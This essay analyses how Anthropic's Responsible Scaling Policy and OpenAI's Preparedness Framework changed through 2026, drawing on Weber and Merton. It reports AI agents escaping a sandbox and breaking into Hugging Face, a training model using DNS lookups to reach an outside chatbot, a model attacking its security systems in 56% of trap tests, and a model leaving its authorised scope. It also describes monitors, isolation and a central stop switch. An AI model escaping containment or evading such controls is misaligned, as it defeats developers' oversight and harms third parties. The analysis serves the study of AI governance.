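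The launch of Claude Opus 4 did not test the policy's commitment to pause, because the safeguards were ready and the model went on sale. This was not a failure of the policy, which seems to have changed what the company built and spent. After its previous model, Anthropic had decided to prepare the ASL-3 measures before it knew whether it would need them. It may have done the work early to avoid having to hold back a product, or to compete for cautious customers. The policy is best understood as replacing the general halt with a limited, private one. After rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic said it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it to.

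### Biosafety or a routinized prophecy

The simplest explanation of the policy's origins does not involve Weber. Anthropic took the levels from biosafety, the written argument from safety engineering and much of the security standard from existing guidance for the computer industry. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) matches tests, thresholds and planned safeguards to prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of China's emergency system. Officials use the same system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health emergencies. If a policy like Anthropic's fits so easily into a system that administrators built for other emergencies, its form can be explained without a charismatic origin.

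The policy's concern with loss of control still reflects the earlier warnings. The 2023 sketch of ASL-4 includes a model that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Anthropic also mentioned systems beyond ASL-4 that could survive concerted human resistance.

Even so, the documents show little of the process Weber described. Christiano and ARC Evals contributed a method and some technical advice, but the policy does not require anyone to trust them personally. Anthropic's chief executive had signed a warning, but under version 2.0 he shared his authority with an office, deciding jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. The evidence on the staff's interests is mixed. The officer's duties grew in version 2.0, and the policy requires a substantial security workforce. However, the same version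 made comprehensive testing less frequent, which is hard to reconcile with staff trying to secure their own employment.

Anthropic's two original ASL-3 triggers developed differently. The danger of biological weapons already had its own experts, laboratories and containment rules, and it became a defined threshold with trials, graders and working safeguards. The danger that a model might act on its own was closer to what was new in the warnings, and by October 2024 its trigger had become a checkpoint. Anthropic still addressed this concern by adding a threshold for models that can automate AI research, and it expected to require a strong argument about the risk of such models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. But in May 2025, the new safeguards came from the biological threshold, and Anthropic had so far only promised to write the argument about unintended goals later.

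## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the policy's lower threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this was getting harder to establish and took more subjective judgement than it would like. On 24 February it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has neither that threshold nor the general promise to pause.

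### From requirements to recommendations

In version 2.2, Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 has two lists, one of what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and one of what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe reliably low. Anthropic uses the second list to guide its planning and lobbying, but does not promise to follow it unilaterally.

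Anthropic justified the split on the grounds that total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

| Danger | Version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Its advice to the industry |
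|---|---|---|---|
| Novices make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Better-resourced groups make worse weapons | Safeguards above ASL-3, largely undefined | ASL-3 safeguards for more uses, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
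| An AI system sabotages its developer's work | No separate threshold | An account of the risk in regular reports | A strong argument that it will not |
| AI automates AI research | Two thresholds with rising requirements | Public goals and regular reports | A strong argument covering users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic stopped listing controls for future safety levels because it found such lists "overly rigid". The ASL label now describes only the protections Anthropic already has. It asks developers for arguments instead, though it conceded that their ideas of a good argument may differ greatly. It thought third parties should eventually decide which developers must make an argument and whether it is adequate. For the most advanced systems, it advises that a developer be able to restrain every insider, including the chief executive, who in Weber's scheme is the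 one person the bureaucracy does not control.

Anthropic's new policy keeps only the higher of its two earlier AI research thresholds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explain that the lower threshold was for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, which Anthropic defined as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. At the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing unintended goals to an acceptable level, but it dropped that commitment before it fell due. Part of it survives in the new sabotage category, which covers a model that tampers with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

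Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds, along with all references to cyber operations, which the old policy had only listed as under assessment. It gave no explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may now consider these dangers unlikely to produce a catastrophe, and a footnote in version 3.0 is consistent with that. It explains catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harm, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In 2023 Anthropic's definition had begun at thousands of deaths. The wording thus moved closer to the one-sentence warning about extinction at the same time as the duties became weaker. (Anthropic deals with the narrower definitions in statutes in a separate compliance document.)

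### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 describes two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay. Both concern a "highly capable" model, meaning one that reaches the AI research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic also promises a significant effort, though not necessarily a delay, to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost.

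Neither promise to delay applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that most worried the people who wanted a pause. Under version 2.0, doubt about a model also led to more protection. Anthropic now has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it expects to often lack this information, so doubt about competitors leaves it free to continue.

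### Reports, reviewers and public goals

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. It describes the threats, evidence and safeguards, estimates the overall risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Staff experts draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and make the final decision on development and deployment.

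The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision, but they must approve it themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and continues partly because its share of that risk is small, the report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The 2024 escape clause included similar duties to acknowledge the danger and press for regulation.

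Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders or the Trust decide whether a report omits that much. The company said in February that its current models did not require a review, though it was running pilots. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or a family or romantic relationship with anyone who works there. They would see a nearly complete text and could publish their disagreements, but they could not block a release.

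The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments and grades its own progress. It also says it will try not to make goals less ambitious simply because it cannot reach them.

### Anthropic's reasons

When Anthropic published the first version of the policy in 2023, it planned to adopt the required safeguards if a model crossed a threshold, and hoped to use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to do the same. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic reported that this plan had mostly failed because its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them.

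Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and used biology as the example. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had adopted the safeguards as a precaution, but being unable to rule out a risk is a weak argument to put to competitors or legislators.

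Anthropic's other reasons were political and practical. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had won little support in the US federal government. One company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards Anthropic had expected to need at higher safety levels. Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute that ranks protections for model weights. RAND had written that its fifth level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

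The ambiguity is real, since the margins of error in the Claude Opus 4 trial covered both an acceptable and an alarming result. Ambiguity is a reason to write vaguer thresholds, but it does not by itself justify weaker consequences. Anthropic had already dealt with it by resolving doubts in favour of caution, and it reported that the ASL-3 safeguards had been feasible at reasonable cost. Precaution at the next level would cost far more, so the case for weaker consequences rests mainly on the argument that some safeguards are impossible. Even that argument is weaker for RAND's fourth level, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Anthropic moved this level, too, from its requirements to its advice, although RAND's remark was about the fifth.

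### Karnofsky on costly triggers

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Karnofsky (2026) presented the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws. He said he did not think current models posed a high catastrophic risk, and he had not only recently realised that regulation was unlikely. He also said he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, although the policy itself gives a "collective action problem" as the reason for the change.

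Karnofsky's argument starts from most readers' understanding of the old policy, under which Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers at the higher thresholds. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He thought this would be a mistake for a company acting alone, since outsiders would probably see it as a false alarm.

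People who expect a ruinous and pointless result when a threshold is reached have a reason not to find that it has been reached. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressures". In Williams and Freund's account of the argument, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, which could mislead everyone else about the risk. The policy also stopped motivating staff. Work on ASL-3 had been urgent because the target was achievable, but staff preparing for ASL-4 could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

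The two decisions Anthropic has explained publicly fit this argument, though neither proves it. In May 2025 it assumed Opus 4 might have crossed a threshold, when the safeguards were ready and affordable. In February 2026 it judged Opus 4.6 had not crossed one. However, Opus 4.6 may have been below the threshold, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

Reducing what a company loses when the trigger is met is also only one remedy. The company could instead give the decision to someone who would not bear the loss, much as public authorities send their own inspectors. Karnofsky's argument may be a better case against self-assessment than against pauses. Some of the incentive to avoid calling a model highly capable also remains in version 3.0, because Anthropic may then have to accept an outside review and, if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors,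 a delay.

### Whether the old promise was unconditional

Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned from the start that Anthropic might change key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic's right to revise is undisputed, but the warning about competitors was originally narrower. Version 1.0 made an exception only for an extreme emergency. METR's introductory post of September 2023 described a broader one, under which a developer that had exhausted the alternatives could keep scaling if it told its staff, its board and state authorities that doing so was no longer safe. Anthropic added a comparable clause to its policy in October 2024. For the first year, the policy was therefore fairly close to an unconditional promise, with the major qualification that the board could amend it.

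People got the impression that the pause commitment was stronger than its text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and citing the sentence in bold type. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Odysseus among the Sirens. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

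Others had been more sceptical of the policy. Before version 3.0, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* called the policy's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause and he did not expect Anthropic to pause. Williams and Freund make a similar point about the escape clause, which made every commitment conditional in principle.

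The condition still changed in an important way, because the 2024 clause applied only if a careless competitor had passed a threshold or was about to. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first. He slightly overstates this, since Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead. But the promise does not cover the weapons thresholds, or a lead of a few months that Anthropic considers insignificant. Williams and Freund explain that the default has also changed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them in response to competitors. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

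### What the critics made of it

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively. They thought Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, because breaking it would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators. They also thought a pause would have shown that the company meant its warnings, and that publishing a Risk Report that described the risks as unacceptable but justified a release would not have the same effect. They worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding any reports. They argued that if Anthropic believes companies cannot solve the problem alone, it should campaign harder for regulation, and that it could also have promised minimum staffing for its goals or required board approval for models above a certain capability.

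Williams and Freund ended up more favourable to the removal, mostly because of what they thought the alternatives were. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and carried it out, which in its own view would have left it behind and unable to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for describing its added risk as small. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option. They had never thought a pause likely, and they noted that Anthropic had lowered none of its existing safeguards and that no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way. Even so, they wrote that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework".

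Mowshowitz is harsher, although he also thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. He says Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, including some people who were deciding whether to support the company or work there. In his view, being right to change course does not excuse it from the consequences. In his second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, he found almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, because Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

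These critics agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, and Mowshowitz knew of essentially nobody who wanted a senseless pause just because the company had promised one. They differ from Williams and Freund mainly on how much a broken promise should reduce trust in the next one.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months, and the AI research threshold caused the most trouble. "Two years of progress in one" could mean that AI doubles the productivity of researchers, or that it doubles the rate at which AI itself improves. In version 3.1, dated 2 April, Anthropic chose the rate of improvement. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold, and two such years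 in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anthropic would compare the actual pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. It also added that models would cross the threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

By 8 July the comparison had caused another problem, which Anthropic addressed in version 3.4. Under the April wording, progress that held steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere could have counted as crossing the threshold. Anthropic excluded this case because a steady trend gives little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The exclusion is sensible as a forecast, but it makes the threshold harder to reach. Because the definition of a highly capable model depends on that threshold, the exclusion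 also narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic must accept an outside review or delay for its competitors' sake.

Other revisions strengthened the checks. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, so management is no longer the only party that can seek one. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public reports but stopped promising the complete text to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must receive the complete text, and the rest get a minimally redacted version.

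### A goal and its grade

One of the first Roadmap goals concerned Claude's Constitution, a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. By 1 October 2026, the company wanted to be regularly checking its training data against the document and assessing whether its models behaved accordingly, partly by examining their internal workings. It also planned to look thoroughly for flaws in its own safety arguments, for instance by testing whether its methods would detect a model it had deliberately trained to misbehave.

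Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contains the grade for this goal, dated 19 October. The company had kept the document current and used evidence from inside the models in all its recent system cards. It had tested its arguments on misbehaving models, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had stopped the routine checks of training data because they found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Anthropic then retired the goal while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

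The entry is candid, since Anthropic could have claimed success. But Anthropic labelled the goal "retired" rather than missed, and the shortfall had no consequences. The current Roadmap, as Anthropic (2026) presents it, has dated goals for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment, the area closest to the original fear that AI systems might act against people. Anthropic did better on a goal that was easier to measure. It built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, which matched or beat the best entry from paid outside testers in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic declared that goal complete almost three months early.

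### Adaptation, goal displacement or candour

By Weber's standards, Anthropic did nothing irregular, because the old policy allowed the board to amend it. Karnofsky complained that readers had treated the policy as a "sacred cow". In Weber's terms, they were giving a recent company rule the respect that belongs to tradition. But they may have taken it as a promise. Someone who makes a promise cannot cancel it alone, whatever procedure they follow, because the other person has a claim on them. Anthropic called its rules commitments and benefited from the trust the word inspires, so its right to amend them does not fully answer Mowshowitz's objection.

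The new policy is more bureaucratic than the old one in that it has more reports, reviewers and briefings, but less so in that there are fewer circumstances in which anyone must stop. One would expect this if a staff kept the parts of a warning that give it continuing work. Karnofsky's own complaint suggests the opposite, since he thought compliance was drawing safety-minded people away from more important tasks. Competition between companies would also have produced the same result, whatever the staff's interests. Mowshowitz concludes that outsiders can now only choose whether to trust Anthropic's leaders to decide well. If he is right, authority has moved partly back from rules to persons, while Weber described a move from persons to rules.

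The American sociologist Robert K. Merton used the term "displacement of goals" for a common failing of bureaucracies, in which officials come to treat following a rule as an end in itself and forget its purpose. Karnofsky's account of the old policy suggests something similar. He suspected that the effort to meet the ASL-3 security standard had favoured a few measures for protecting model weights over many small, dull improvements, and he was unsure whether the work on jailbreaks had deserved so much attention. If he was right, the rewrite partly corrected a displacement that had already begun. The same could happen to Risk Reports if publishing them on time became the goal and nobody acted on their contents. Anthropic's decision to stop a check that found nothing is slight evidence against such a displacement.

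It is fair to call the new thresholds an adaptation, because the tests failed to give clear answers. The removal of the pause commitment is better explained as candour about a rule that Anthropic would probably not have followed. The person who led the rewrite thought that obeying the old rule at the next level would be a mistake, and he had pressed for the change for about a year. The announcement was honest, but for some of that time outsiders relied on a promise that an influential insider wanted to withdraw.

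Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause. The company did delay some of its work later in 2026, and since version 3.1 the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even where no rule requires it. The company's newest policy goal, due on 15 January 2027, is a framework that governments could use to target the pace of AI development directly. Anthropic has promised to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

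## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its training pauses in 2026

In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still contained a rule for halting development of the company's most dangerous models. OpenAI cited the framework in August when it stopped some work on an unreleased model. It also halted or held back other work that summer and autumn, partly for reasons the framework does not cover.

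### The version of December 2023

OpenAI (2023) published the framework as a beta on 18 December 2023, less than seven months after its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, explained why in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023): "We really need to have science." He was appealing to method, whereas the May statement had relied on the standing of its signatories. The science was still limited, and OpenAI described its own risk levels as speculative.

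The framework covered cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated the risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. A model reached critical autonomy if it could survive and copy itself with minimal human instruction, steal its own weights, or do AI research without people. In its table of risk levels, OpenAI wrote that the last of these "could set off an intelligence explosion", the same language used in warnings about AI.

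Each model received one score without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. If a model scored critical without safeguards, OpenAI also needed dependable evidence that it would not begin critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. The Preparedness Framework called pausing "the last resort (but potentially necessary)".

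### The version of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. It defines severe harm as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, almost the same scale as in Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophe.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cyber, CBRN, persuasion, model autonomy | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement |
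| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Before release | Risk with safeguards no higher than medium | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| During development | Risk with safeguards no higher than high | Security controls at High; at Critical, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which must then be in place |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scores | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
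| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | Given low priority |
| Careless competitors | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on three conditions |

A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices make known threats, and Critical if it helps experts create a highly dangerous new one or can complete the whole process by itself.

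OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. In 2023 it had described critical persuasion as a weapon for controlling nation-states, and machine-made propaganda was the first harm in the March 2023 letter. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the Research Categories, which are dangers it studies without setting thresholds. It also split up model autonomy, keeping a threshold for self-improvement but moving self-copying and resistance to shutdown to the Research Categories because it did not consider those threat models mature enough. Anthropic had downgraded its own autonomy trigger six months earlier. At both companies, the danger of a model acting on its own lost its firm threshold, while the danger of people misusing a model for biological weapons kept one.

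OpenAI also lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In 2023 a model had to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" to count as critical, but in 2025 it only had to be able to do so in many well-protected critical systems. OpenAI slightly raised the threshold for biology by removing a clause under which a model was critical if it let anyone at all make a known weapon.

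The clause on competitors resembles Anthropic's 2024 escape clause but is stricter in one respect. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

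If a model reached the Critical level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It did not say what that standard was, which left the conditions for resuming development vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the new version, pointed out the omission. OpenAI had no Critical model at the time and wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had one.

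### Who decides

A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the SAG, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

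The SAG has many of the marks of a Weberian office, including a defined jurisdiction, written reports and a place in a hierarchy. But the company's leaders appoint its members and chair, and members serve one-year terms, so the people who assess a release depend on its proponents for reappointment. The 2025 text omits the 2023 requirement that leaders consult the board on these appointments. The SAG only advises OpenAI's chief executive, whereas Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides jointly with Anthropic's chief executive.

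### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, could hack. The agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part along with an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened.

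OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Yet OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework had warned that a model with High hacking ability that could also act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. The framework set a threshold for hacking but listed long-range autonomy only as a Research Category.

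OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues something its developer did not intend. It is unclear whether a test run counts as deployment. OpenAI later wrote that retrospective tests suggested the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, its research systems had weaker protection than its products, as one might expect under a framework that deals mostly with release.

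OpenAI responded to the incident by immediately pausing inference (the running of trained models) in its research clusters wherever a model could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. The framework requires OpenAI to review safeguards that seem not to be working and allows it to speed up urgent decisions, but it has no rule for stopping after a breach. The damage also fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

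### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July attack. It had concluded this the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It therefore paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

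This halt did come from a written threshold. OpenAI cited the framework's definition of Critical and listed its measures as consequences of the finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise describes the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI acted without being certain that the model had reached the threshold, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. The framework supports this because it calls for extra safeguards on any model that developers forecast to be Critical.

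The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until a Critical standard exists, but OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls and continued some Astra training. This complied with the rule if the new controls amounted to the missing standard, but OpenAI did not say clearly whether they did. The framework thus made OpenAI stop some work, but OpenAI's managers decided how much.

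OpenAI had reason to expect that it would need the missing standard. Late in 2025, in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it reported that scores on hacking challenges had risen from 27% to 76% between two models released three months apart. It said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It released the first model it treated as High in cyber in February 2026, and the question of the next level arose with Astra six months later.

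### The reinforcement-learning pause

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed two further halts. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's scoring system rewards successful attempts. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones.

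In its August post, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and said it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it linked the two-week pause only to the incident. Neither post gives dates for that pause, so it is unclear how much of it came before the finding on Astra. The pause is best described as caused by the incident, with its length chosen by management. OpenAI also held the large training run for future versions of Astra until it had set higher requirements for the training environment, and restarted it on 28 August. The evidence about Astra probably mattered more to this delay than to the two-week pause, but OpenAI presented the delay as its own decision and cited no clause that required it.

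### Designation and release

By 1 September OpenAI had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. Experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. When OpenAI announced the rating, it also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. The news agency AFP reported that the rollout began two days later.

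OpenAI published some evidence for its judgement. It built a test, based on the July incident, that gave models a very hard task and the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

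The first result is striking, but OpenAI designed the trap after a known failure and ran it in a simulation, and Astra might behave differently in a situation nobody has thought of. OpenAI also chose the tests and decided what score was good enough. The 2023 version would at least have required it to test Astra with safeguards in place and reach a risk score of medium or below. OpenAI abandoned that method in 2025 because it considered re-running capability tests on a model with safeguards a flawed way to measure those safeguards. The 2025 wording, "sufficiently minimize", does not set a numerical threshold.

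### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error in the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet, reports that the model used these lookups to contact an outside chatbot. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October without live internet access. The pause lasted at most eleven days.

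An incident caused this halt as well. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* cites OpenAI's blog post as the source for this and reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

OpenAI's new monitoring worked much better this time. Business Today reported that it flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the isolation failed again, even after weeks of work to strengthen it.

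OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives this decision as an example of what it does "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", but does not name a threshold. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's managers apparently made the decision based on their own tests, before the model had caused any reported harm outside the company.

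| What OpenAI stopped in 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Running models with code or internet tools in research clusters, July | Incident |
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, two weeks | Incident; management chose the length |
| Astra work below the new security requirements, from 7 August | Written threshold; management chose the scope |
| The largest reinforcement-learning run, until 28 August | Management judgement, after the incident and the finding on Astra |
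| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | Incident |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Management judgement, after internal tests |

### Safety cases, reviews and a central switch

By 18 November OpenAI had divided its work into three stages. In research, it trains and tests models in sandboxes. In internal deployment, its employees use them for practical work, and in external deployment, outsiders do. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI relies most on isolation and monitoring in the first stage, when it knows least about how the model behaves, and more on the model's alignment later. This fills a gap in the 2025 framework, under which OpenAI assessed most models shortly before release.

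OpenAI also introduced safety cases, the structured arguments that Anthropic had borrowed from engineering in 2024. The Insider reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI applies safety cases to individual jobs inside the company, whereas Anthropic had used them to argue that a whole model was far enough from a threshold.

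A central system called Control Room enforces this. Each job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model needs Control Room's approval before it produces an answer. If someone stops the job, the model stops producing answers within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop until it recovers. Separate models monitor the training and can trigger a stop. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

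These are the most bureaucratic rules in OpenAI's documents, in Weber's sense. Their triggers are specific, the default is to stop, and a junior employee can apply them without asking the chief executive whether the danger is real. But they govern only single jobs. For larger decisions about whether a model may move to the next stage, OpenAI wrote only that the SAG "may" review its determinations, under the board committee's oversight.

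### How much the framework did

A favourable account of 2026 would point out that OpenAI accepted expense and delays to follow its own rules. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. When it later called for shared limits on superintelligence, it said that it had paused in September despite losing ground to competitors, according to РБК-Україна, a Ukrainian news outlet. OpenAI has not published a figure for these losses and has an interest in making them sound large. But it did delay its biggest training run and withhold a finished product, which a company would not do if its rules were only for show.

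The Astra finding also bears on Karnofsky's argument that companies will avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold if the consequences are ruinous. OpenAI's rule called for a halt, but the company still announced within days that Astra might be Critical. This is only slight evidence against the argument, because OpenAI had left the conditions for restarting blank and could fill them in itself. The finding therefore led to weeks of partial delay, whereas Karnofsky feared a pause of years.

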